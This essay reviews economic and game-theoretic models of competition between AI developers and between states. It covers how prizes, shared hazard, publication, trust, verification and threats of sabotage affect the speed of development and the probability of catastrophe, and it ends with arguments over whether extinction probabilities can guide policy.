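### Compute, knowledge and hazard

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models developers that choose how fast to go and quantifies the result. Each developer divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) between serving customers, capability research and safety research. In the baseline, 45% goes to customers, 50% to capability and 5% to safety. Total compute doubles every six months whatever the developer does.

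Capability $F$ runs from 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls the time between these points the takeoff period. Capability grows at the rate

$$\dot F=\phi(F)\,(xK)^{1/2},$$

where $x$ is the share of compute that goes to capability research and $K$ is total compute. The factor $\phi(F)$ grows tenfold over the takeoff, because better models help with research. The square root means that four times the compute only doubles the speed. A developer that halves its research share finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18, because it reaches each later stage with more compute.

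Safety knowledge $S$ builds up with time, and it reduces the hazard at every later stage:

$$\lambda=\big[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\big]\,e^{-S}.$$

The term $h(F)$ is the state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in use for a month. The term $k(F)\dot F$ is the step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. The step hazard grows with the speed of progress. A year of safety research at the baseline share cuts both hazards to about 36% of what they would have been.

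Adding up the hazard over the takeoff gives the cumulative hazard $H$, and the probability of catastrophe is $1-e^{-H}$. A 75% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. In the baseline, three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in roughly the last three months of an 18-month takeoff.

When developers slow down, they know more about safety by the time they reach each stage, but they also spend more months there, exposed to state hazard. Gan defines the value of a month as the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. A value of 1% means that the extra month lowers cumulative hazard by 0.01.

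### The prize and the 8.3% hurdle

A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them hope to earn. If they avoid one, each keeps an enterprise value $B$, and one of them also wins a commercial prize $\Pi$. Developer $n$ tries to maximise

$$U_n=e^{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_m H(x_m)}\;e^{-rT(x_n)}\;(\Pi p_n+B),$$

the probability of avoiding catastrophe, times a discount for finishing later, times its expected earnings. Here $N$ is the number of developers, $T$ is the month in which a developer finishes, $r$ is the monthly discount rate, and $p_n$ is developer $n$'s chance of winning the prize.

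A developer that finishes early is more likely to win but is not certain to, since customers may later switch to a better model. In the baseline, a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against any one rival by 2.5. A developer a year ahead of both its rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level. The prize is half of the industry's total value.

A developer keeps adding research until one more month of delay would save enough hazard to be worth its cost. With $V$ for the value of a month, $\pi$ for the prize's share of industry value and $\kappa$ for the effect of a month's head start on the logarithm of the odds, the race settles where

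$$V=r+(N-1)\,r+\kappa\,(N-1)\,\pi.$$

With three developers, the right-hand side is 8.3% a month. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, because earnings that arrive a month later are worth 0.25% less. Only this part would matter to someone choosing one speed for the whole industry.

Another 0.50% comes from hazard that a developer does not count. Each developer's research produces only a third of the industry's hazard, so a developer that delays alone avoids a third of the hazard that all three would avoid by delaying together. A single developer will therefore accept a month's delay only if it is three times as valuable, 0.75% instead of 0.25%.

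The race accounts for the remaining 7.5%. Finishing a month earlier raises a developer's expected payoff by 2.5% because it improves the odds of winning the prize, and this figure also triples because the developer's share of the hazard is one third. If the value of a month were 5%, every racing developer would reject a delay worth twenty times what the industry as a whole would require.

### What would slow the race

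Gan compares the race with a common rule that binds every developer to the same research share, and with versions of the race that lack one of its two driving forces.

| Situation | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute for capability research | Takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
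| No contest for the prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. But if developers already counted all the hazard they add, the risk would be 33%, and removing the contest would close only 39% of the original gap. The effects of the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other, so no single percentage measures how much of the gap is due to the contest. Gan averages the results of removing the contest first and removing it second, and attributes 65% of the gap to it.

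The common rule is very demanding because it stops almost all capability research for nearly six years, during which total compute would grow about 2,900-fold. The model also assumes that safety knowledge accumulates at the same monthly rate throughout, even though researchers would have only weaker models to study. If they can learn much of what they need only from stronger models, the 6% risk estimate is too low. Under a rule that could delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, 7.7% of compute would go to capability research and the risk would be 47%.

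One developer acting alone reduces the risk much less. If it adopts the common rule's 0.06% while the others respond as they like, they slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%. Most of that reduction comes from the first developer's own slowdown. The risk would have fallen to about 61% even if its rivals had not slowed, because each developer accounts for a third of the hazard in the model.

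Even this limited response from rivals depends on the size of the prize. With three developers, when one slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is more than three times the enterprise value each would keep, and speed up if it is less. Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times that value, so a small slowdown by one developer does not change the others' speed.

Requiring more safety research also has a limited benefit, because it makes going fast less dangerous and developers respond by going faster. If every developer has to spend 25% of its compute on safety, they all put the remaining 75% into capability research and leave nothing for customers. The risk is then 53.6%, but it would be about 46% if they kept capability research at 50%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which audits safety but does not limit speed, to leave the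 race as fast as before.

### Why publishing everything could slow developers down

In Gan's model, open publication slows AI development, even though it spares developers from rediscovering what their competitors already know. If every developer publishes its capability findings at once, they all work from the same knowledge and finish at the same time. Extra research then gives no developer a lead, so there is no race.

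A shared frontier also removes the uncounted hazard. When developers work separately, a developer that does more research gets the full benefit of finishing sooner but produces only a third of the industry's hazard. When three developers share a frontier, each one's research has a third of the effect on both the common finishing date and the common hazard. Each developer therefore weighs the two in the same proportion as the whole industry would, and the race settles where $V=r$. Average research falls to the common rule's 0.06%, compared with 0.33% if only the contest disappeared.

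This requires complete and immediate publication. A developer that can delay releasing its findings has a head start during the delay, which restores part of the race. It can also do private research outside the shared frontier. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who can read whatever domestic developers publish. The risk in the model comes from misaligned AI, so the danger that published findings help someone build a weapon is not included. The model also does not explain why developers competing for a prize would agree to publish. It gives a reason to think that sharing capability research weakens the motive to race, but little support for releasing today's AI models.

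### What Gan assumed and where the model breaks

The 75% risk and the 50% research share are inputs to the model. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and assumed the research share. The example also gives a 40% risk if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan uses that 40% as the risk after a 12-month pause in capability research, which is Gan's own assumption. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would choose the 50% research share. The contest's 7.5% is therefore what remains of the 8.3% after subtracting the 0.75% explained by discounting and uncounted hazard, and nobody has measured it in a market. The results for the other situations are outputs of the model, but they depend on these inputs.

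This is awkward for the view that a prior misdescribes the problem, because one group's judgement about catastrophe sets the scale of every hazard in the model. The game replaces a single fixed probability with a response function, and someone still has to supply a point on it. Gan also refitted the model to a lower risk:

| | Racing risk set at 75% | Racing risk set at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
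| Hurdle for a racing developer | 8.3% a month | 1.7% a month |
| Research share without the contest | 0.33% | 5.2% |
| Part of the gap closed by removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Average over both orders | 65% | 44% |

The common rule still does much better than racing, but it now removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. On average, the contest is no longer the larger cause of the risk. Someone who starts from 25% should therefore worry relatively more about the hazard that developers don't count and less about the prize.

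For some inputs, such as a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest in the model makes racing at 50% an equilibrium. A short takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, so a developer that hurries avoids more exposure. In an 18-month takeoff, a month's delay lowers the hazard by 10.8% through better knowledge and raises it by 2.6% through longer exposure. In a nine-month takeoff, the figures are 11.0% and 6.4%. With the contest at its baseline strength, developers then race at 95%, the most they can do while keeping 5% for safety.

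The fit also fails if the racing risk is below about 11.8%, because discounting and uncounted hazard alone then push developers past 50%. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, but argues that an estimate for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than one that allows for other possibilities. The fit fails too if state hazard makes up more than about 79% of the total, or if the 12-month pause would leave a risk above about 49%. Gan also searched for an equilibrium in which all developers choose the same share, and found none when safety research was half as productive as in the baseline.

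If people learned nothing from safety research, a month's delay would only add exposure to risk. Developers would then not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule, so the case for restraint here depends entirely on how quickly people learn to make AI safe.

### More developers and fewer resources

In these models, breaking up a dominant company tends to make a race more dangerous, even though it usually helps customers. As the number of developers in Gan's model rises from two to three to four, the hurdle rises from 5.0% to 8.3% to 10.6% a month, research from 11% to 50% to the 95% maximum, and the risk from 53% to 75% to 81%.

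In these figures, the industry's total hazard at a given common speed stays the same however many developers there are, so each developer accounts for less of it as the number grows. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, individual developers may slow down as others join, but total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated with one to five developers.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which each developer divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts a larger share of it to speed. In Gan's model, by contrast, developers keep all their compute when a competitor enters.

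Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that once the number of developers passes a critical level, they race even though the expected value of building artificial general intelligence is negative. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a developer that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another, so it may as well try to win. This could explain how company leaders can sincerely warn of disaster while investing billions in the same technology.

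The critical number also matters for limits on compute. Giving each developer more resources always speeds up the expected arrival of general AI, but its effect on risk changes sign at that number. Below that number, more resources can reduce risk because developers can do more safety research. If a government merged developers and also restricted their compute, the restriction might therefore counteract the safety benefit of the merger.

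Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding developers usually increases the danger, with one exception. When skill matters a great deal and each developer knows only its own capability, having more developers makes it less likely that a weak and reckless one wins.

### When developers can watch and respond

A developer that chooses only once cannot reward a rival for slowing down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers that can change speed at any moment. Safety advances at a fixed speed $g$, slower than the developers' top speed of 1, and catastrophe is possible only when the more advanced developer is ahead of safety. The developers can race at full speed or pace themselves by keeping level with safety, which carries no risk.

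A developer's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at rate $\beta$ with its rival's. If both developers slow down, each loses some of the profit growth from its own capability but avoids some of the harm from its rival's, for a net loss of $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses $(1-g)\alpha$. The outcome depends on how these losses compare with the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard under which racing would be worth as much as it is under the actual, rising hazard.

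| Effective hazard | If $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, $g=0.5$ | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two losses | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Above 1.0 | Pacing only |

At an effective hazard of 0.9, two level developers that pace themselves forever each earn 0.400 per unit of initial profit, against 0.345 from racing. A developer with a small lead that paces alone until its rival catches up, then races again, would earn only 0.340. Both would prefer that both pace, but neither gains by slowing down if its rival is sure to race. The range in which this happens is wider when $\beta$ is larger, meaning that each developer's progress hurts the other more.

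So greater danger can end a race in this model, whereas in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues developers may race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off. Developers in this model can respond to each other, and a leader that slows down directly reduces the hazard, because the hazard depends only on the most advanced system. Faster safety progress and more patient developers also favour pacing. But if capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much.

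Secrecy makes pacing harder. When developers hide new models until they deploy them, one of them can race unseen and build a lasting lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle range, if the possible hazard stays low enough, pacing lasts only while the delay in discovering a rival's new model is below a certain limit. They suggest that placing outside evaluators within the companies could shorten this delay.

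This result seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that developers are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, but the two results concern different kinds of information. A developer that knows a rival's capability before making a single, final choice can judge how much safety to give up. If it can instead see the rival's speed as the race goes on, it can hold back on the condition that the rival does too. A regulator could in principle check how fast each company is working and share that information, but it would be hard to do so without also revealing who is ahead.

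### Does a game only move the ambiguity?

A sceptic can object that these economists have replaced one unknown probability with several unknown payoffs and beliefs. For example, Gan had to choose either the prize's share of industry value or the importance of a head start, because the assumed race fixes only their product. An expert who doesn't know how large the prize is can't say much about the risk of racing. If the prize is a quarter of industry value instead of half, and the importance of a head start stays the same, developers put 8.4% of compute into research and the risk is 49%. If the prize is three quarters of industry value, the risk is 81%.

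The move still helps because people can gather evidence about a prize, such as how often customers switch to a better model and how much the second company to offer a product usually earns. Nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. The risk under the common rule also stays at 5.8% for all three sizes of prize, because a rule that binds everyone leaves nothing to win by going faster. So experts who disagree about the prize can still agree on which policy is safer.

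They could not do that if they disagreed about how quickly safety knowledge builds up. Such a disagreement is uncertainty about a response function, which the government can handle by putting weights on worldviews or by using an ambiguity set. With the game, the government can calculate how rivals would react under each worldview, where an expert would otherwise have to guess.

The objection is stronger for beliefs. Fudenberg and Koh show in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that the outcome can depend on how much two developers trust each other. In their model, each developer can stop for good, but suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. The danger is high enough that a rational developer would stop at once if it knew that its rival would too. When trust is low, both developers race until catastrophe in every equilibrium. When trust is high, two rational developers are very unlikely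 to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing until catastrophe are both equilibria.

With intermediate trust, even perfect knowledge of the technology and the payoffs would not give a single probability of catastrophe, because the game has two equilibria. An analyst has to put weights on them or guard against the worse one. In the game, which equilibrium occurs depends on what developers expect of each other, and a government may be able to change those expectations.

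A policy that helps each developer learn sooner that the other has stopped needs careful design. Each developer then loses less by waiting for confirmation instead of stopping first, and if both wait, neither stops. Fudenberg and Koh found that at intermediate trust, faster detection can remove the equilibrium in which both stop early, and restore it only once detection is fast enough.

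## Treating the risk as the result of rivalry between states

A government may expect to lose its independence if it loses an AI race, whereas a company would lose customers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers of a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people: a rival may win, the rivalry may turn into war, or humanity may lose control of the AI. A government that fears defeat as much as loss of control has a reason to race even if the technology is very dangerous, and no regulator has the authority to impose a common rule on both countries.

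*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the fear of defeat as a formula in which each state's utility is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state therefore always loses utility by pausing while its rival races. The formula leaves out catastrophe because the paper treats defeat as an immediate risk and misaligned AI as a later one. States with this utility will race however dangerous the technology is, but only because the danger doesn't affect their utility. A model has to include the fears of both defeat and catastrophe to show whether governments are bound to race.

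### A race or a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built such a model with two states, each of which either races or pauses. A state that wins safely gets 1. If its rival wins safely, it gets $1-W$, where $W$, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. A catastrophe gives both states $-C$, so $C=10$ means a catastrophe is ten times as bad as a safe win is good.

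If a racing state wins, its AI causes a catastrophe with a probability of 15%, a figure that Roussel and colleagues based on surveys of AI researchers. A pausing state's AI is always safe. Racing makes a state more likely to win, though. When both states make the same choice, a state with a lead of $\Delta$ in capability wins with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}},$$

and racing against a pausing rival adds 0.15 to a state's lead. The symbol $\sigma$ stands for technological uncertainty. If two states are level, a lone racer wins 82% of the time when $\sigma$ is 0.1 and 68% of the time when it is 0.2. Roussel and colleagues describe $\sigma$ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But one side always builds it in their equations, so $\sigma$ really measures how much luck decides the winner.

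A state's expected utility is then

$$EU=p\,[s-(1-s)C]+(1-p)\,[s'(1-W)-(1-s')C],$$

where $p$ is its chance of winning, $s$ is its own safety level (1 if it pauses, 0.85 if it races) and $s'$ is its rival's. The tables below give the payoffs for two level states with $W=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$. Each cell shows state A's payoff and then state B's.

If $C=1$:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.06, 0.57 |
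| A races | 0.57, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.28 |

If $C=10$:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | −1.04, −0.53 |
| A races | −0.53, −1.04 | −1.08, −1.08 |

In the first table, each state does better by racing, no matter what the other does. Both therefore race and accept a 15% risk of catastrophe, although both would prefer to pause together. In the second table, each does better by pausing, no matter what the other does, so a moratorium would last without a treaty to enforce it. Pausing is only slightly better if the rival races, because pausing alone lowers the risk only from 15% to about 12%.

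### Four strategic worlds

A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

$$C\ge\frac{W}{1-s}\,(1-e^{-B})(1-P)-1,$$

and prefers to pause even against a racing rival if

$$C\ge\frac{sW}{1-s}\,(e^{B}-1)(1-P)-1.$$

Here $s$ is the safety level of a racing state, $P$ is the state's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and $B=(1-s)/\sigma$ measures how much racing helps. For the evenly matched states in the tables, the two thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9.

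Both states race when $C$ is below 1.6, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, and both pause when it is above 8.9, which they call Safe Harmony. Between these thresholds, in what they call Trust, each state does what it expects the other to do. At $C=5$, for example, each gets 0.50 if both pause and −0.33 if both race, but a state that pauses alone gets −0.43.

The fourth world, Subversion, can occur only if one state is ahead of the other. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and $C$ is 2. The frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway. The laggard races because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. If $C$ were above about 3.6, the laggard would pause too, and neither state would have to trust the other, because the frontrunner would pause whatever the laggard did.

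The thresholds for level states move a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| $W=1$, $\sigma=0.1$, 15% risk | $C$ above 1.6 | $C$ above 8.9 |
| More luck ($\sigma=0.2$) | $C$ above 0.8 | $C$ above 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage ($W=0.7$) | $C$ above 0.8 | $C$ above 5.9 |
| Racing carries a 30% risk | $C$ above 0.6 | $C$ above 21.3 |

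A moratorium is easier when defeat is less harmful or when racing adds less to a state's chance of winning. In the last row, doubling the risk makes a joint pause easier to sustain but a lone pause much harder, because in this model a state that takes more risk also moves faster.

### Moving when moving has negative value

Tan's model of two players deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence gives a bleaker result. The model uses the theory of real options, which treats an irreversible investment as something like a financial option. Suppose a factory costs 10 to build and will be worth either 16 or 6 next year, with equal probability. Building it today brings an expected profit of 1. Waiting a year and building only if the factory is worth 16 brings an expected profit of 3, ignoring interest. Waiting is worth more when the possible outcomes are further apart.

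Waiting should be especially valuable with AI, because it gives researchers time to make the system safe. Tan writes the chance of safe deployment as $\pi(\tau)=1-e^{-\lambda\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the time spent on safety research and $\lambda$ is how quickly it pays off. But a rival may deploy in the meantime. If the winner takes everything, the player who deploys first (the leader) and the one who does not (the follower) get

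$$L=\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I,\qquad F=-(1-\pi)D.$$

$V$ is the value of working AI, $D$ is the harm a catastrophe does to each player, and $I$ is the cost of deploying.

If $V=20$, $D=100$, $I=1$ and the chance of safety $\pi$ is 80%, leading is worth −5 and following is worth −20, so a player deploys despite expecting a loss. With the other values unchanged, a player deploys whenever $V$ is above $I/\pi=1.25$, but deployment has a positive value only when $V$ is above 26.25. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". Doubling $D$ raises the upper threshold to 51.25 without changing the lower one, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which players deploy at an expected loss.

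With the same numbers, a nuclear power would hold back. If neither side strikes, both survive, so waiting is worth about 0, which is better than −5. Tan's follower can't get this payoff by waiting, because the model assumes that the rival deploys, with the same 80% chance of safety. The result depends mostly on this assumption, since both players would be better off waiting if the rival would wait too. Tan justifies the assumption by considering only the end of a race already under way, and leaves it to later research to work out the full value of being able to wait. The model shows what a player should do if its rival can't be stopped, but gives little reason to think this is the case.

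### Warning a rival

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, governments act on their beliefs about the cost of catastrophe, $C$. Two governments that put $C$ at 1 will race, but they will pause if they come to put it at 10. Persuading a rival that a catastrophe would be worse than it thinks can therefore change which game the two are playing.

The rival has good reason to doubt a state's warning, because the state gains from the rival's pause whatever it believes about the danger. If the rival pauses, the state races at $C=1$ and gets 0.57 instead of 0.28, while at $C=10$ it pauses and gets 0.50 instead of −1.04. A government that is sincerely afraid would therefore send the same warning as one that only wants a head start, and the rival can't tell from the warning alone which kind sent it. Test results that the rival can reproduce would be more persuasive, since they don't depend on the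 sender's honesty.

A warning about catastrophe may not slow the race, even if both sides believe it. In Tan's basic model, a larger $D$ changes neither player's choice. If each player also thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, leading gains an extra payoff of $D(\pi_{\text{self}}-\pi_{\text{rival}})$, which Tan calls a saviour premium. Suppose $D$ is 100 and a government thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 70%. The premium is 10, which adds to the 15 by which leading already beat following. Because the premium grows in proportion to $D$, the governments most afraid of a catastrophe would be the most eager to deploy first.

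Roussel and colleagues believe that the perceived cost of catastrophe is rising. They point to public statements by AI researchers, a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety that year. This is weak evidence about $C$, because a government can sign a declaration about catastrophic risk and still fear defeat more, and American polls are a poor guide to what leaders in Beijing believe.

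Beliefs about a rival's plans matter as much as beliefs about the technology. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least judging by what it says and does in public, and they note that the technology industry does much of the lobbying behind the American story of a race. In the Trust world, such a story can be self-fulfilling, because if Beijing concludes that Washington is racing, Beijing's best response is to race too.

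A government can also try to make defeat look less terrible to its rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. This would lower the $W$ that a rival perceives, and a fall from 1 to 0.7 would lower the threshold for a joint pause from 1.6 to 0.8. Patell and Guest see two main obstacles. Any penalty for breaking the promise may look trivial beside what a dominant country could gain, and a later government may not share the intentions of the one that promised. They think restraint is more feasible if the rival is unsure whether AI could bring such dominance.

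Making one's own country harder to defeat requires less trust. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes the race to the expectation that whoever builds artificial general intelligence first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It proposes building resilience so that a country would lose less by coming second.

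### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states should deter each other from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening sabotage. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that detected a dangerous project would begin with covert interference and could escalate to cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. The threat is meant to deter states by making such a project likely to fail.

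*Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and argues that the proposal has difficulty meeting most of them. A state must be able to see when its rival has crossed a red line. Hendrycks's example is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, but developers could approach that point in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Abecassis replies that this is circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

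Abecassis also doubts that sabotage can stop a project. Developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy, and even the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If sabotage only causes delay, a state that expects to dominate the world will accept the delay, and the other side may turn to wider attacks that risk war.

Delay may be more useful than this suggests. In the first payoff table, a lone racer has an 82% chance of winning. If the other state could cut this below about 71% by sabotage, racing against a pausing rival would no longer be the better choice, even at $C=1$. The sabotage would need to remove only about two fifths of the speed that racing adds. But it would not end a race that had already begun, because a state that paused and sabotaged its rival to this extent would get a payoff of about 0.18, compared with 0.28 from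 racing. Abecassis reports something similar from tabletop exercises, in which the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects and both carried on more slowly.

### Hidden projects and divided governments

Sabotage and moratoriums both require each state to know what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that states could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. If China bought chips for a national cloud service, American officials might attack because they thought it was racing to build superintelligence. Or they might count chips and data centres correctly but miss a better algorithm, as many of them seem to have done before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Each state also has a reason to understate its progress by spreading false reports.

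Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (AI Frontiers) that intelligence agencies already spy on rival AI projects and prepare attacks on data centres, because that is their job. This makes it likely that states will be able to sabotage rival projects, but it does not show that they will interpret the evidence correctly, which is what the critics doubt.

The worse a catastrophe would be (the higher $C$ is), the less certain a state needs to be that its rival will honor a moratorium. Suppose the rival is level with it in the race and promises to pause, but may be racing in secret. Under the payoff tables' assumptions, the state should still pause at $C=5$ unless it thinks the chance of cheating is above about 80%. At $C=2$, a 21% chance is enough to make it race. A government that takes catastrophe very seriously can therefore accept quite poor verification, but it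 would have to believe that its rival had reached the same conclusion.

Good verification can also become dangerous late in a race. Tan argues that it calms both sides while neither is close to deployment, because a leader that can see its rival is far behind has time for safety work. But once the laggard sees that the leader is nearly ready, it may deploy an unsafe system rather than lose. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, which would make monitoring chips less useful.

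The analysis so far treats each state as a single player with one aim. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president also has an election to win, which can favour short-term choices over the national interest. American policy has not followed a single aim either. As Rendall and colleagues point out, Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, while American officials describe AI as a race with China. Private companies with their own aims are building the technology. A rival trying to work out the American strategy from these actions may therefore infer one that no one in Washington chose.

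### Changing the payoffs

Modelers choose the payoffs in these games, and small changes can turn a race into a moratorium. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) assigns a payoff of 3 to a state that races alone, and raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to account for the benefits of deterrence and cooperation. If mutual restraint were worth 3, a state with a restrained rival would be indifferent between racing and holding back, but at 5 it prefers to hold back, and the game becomes one of trust. The paper's reasons for the increase are sensible, but they don't establish that the number should be 5 rather than 3.5 or 50.

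*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives a range instead. If winning is worth at most 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe without an agreement is at least 10%, an agreement is stable as long as a state that breaks it has less than a 74% chance of winning. The 74% figure matches a calculation in which keeping the agreement is worth 1 and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. In the same calculation, the limit would be 56% if winning were worth 2. The agreement would be more stable for a government that thought catastrophe was worse than defeat.

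Few of these calculations include the harm a war would cause. Patell and Guest note that a rival might attack because it fears American dominance, even if such dominance is technically impossible. A government that expected racing to provoke an attack would have another reason to pause, which the payoff tables omit.

### A government that doubts its own estimate

Suppose a government thinks the risk from racing could be anywhere from 5% to 25%. To separate this uncertainty from the question of speed, we hold the lone racer's chance of winning at 82% and set $C$ to 5. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the government then does better to race if the risk is below about 6.5% and to pause if it is above about 22.5%, whatever its rival does. Between those values, it should do what it expects its rival to do.

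An expected utility maximiser whose estimates average 15% is in that middle range, so it pauses only if it trusts its rival enough. A government that follows maxmin judges both options at a risk of 25% and pauses whatever the rival does. For such a government, doubt about the risk is a strong reason for restraint.

In Tan's model, the same doubt makes no difference. With the numbers used above, leading beats following by 18 if the risk is 5% and by 14 if it is 25%. Following is better only if the risk is above 95%, because the prize is then too unlikely to justify the cost of deploying. A government that guards against the worst case still deploys, because the worst case is equally bad for the follower.

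The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens if a government waits. In the first model, the rival may pause too, or the government may win with a safe system of its own, so waiting lowers the risk. In Tan's model, the rival deploys anyway, and no more safely. A government whose estimate of the risk lies between 6.5% and 22.5% therefore gains more from finding out what its rival would do than from refining the estimate.

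## Choosing policy without catastrophe probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasts of human extinction from AI should not guide policy. They don't object to such forecasts as research, or to companies using them privately. But a government can impose burdens on people against their will, and they think it should not do so based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government restricts the open release of AI models because experts put the risk at 10%, it has to explain to the people it harms where the 10% came from.

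### Where a probability could come from

The explanation could rest on past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different comparison group might change the estimate by about 20%, a difference they can accept. For extinction from AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

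A good theory could make up for the lack of past cases, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin world agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. Some researchers have tried to predict when AI will match people by estimating how much computation a human brain performs. That estimate is uncertain, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AI.

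That leaves the forecaster's judgement. In a tournament in late 2022, AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The forecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a record on other questions can show which forecasters to trust on very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to identify the better forecaster with a logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. This is less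 of a problem for higher estimates. Someone who gave 10% to events with a true chance of 1% would stand out after a hundred of them, because about one would happen instead of ten. But success at predicting events such as elections would still be weak evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the forecasts are too high, because people often go into AI research believing that AI will change the world, and worry about AI draws people into forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor leave possible underestimates aside because they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it gives no reason to think the low estimates are more accurate.

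### One number and two policies

Because risk depends on policy, a forecast of 3% by 2100 includes an unstated guess about policy, which strengthens the case against a single headline probability. Even if the forecaster had a perfect track record, a government could not learn from the forecast how much of the 3% it could remove. A reader commenting on the essay adds that AI, unlike asteroids or the climate, has no baseline in which nobody tries to reduce the risk, because companies would make their systems more controllable anyway, to sell them.

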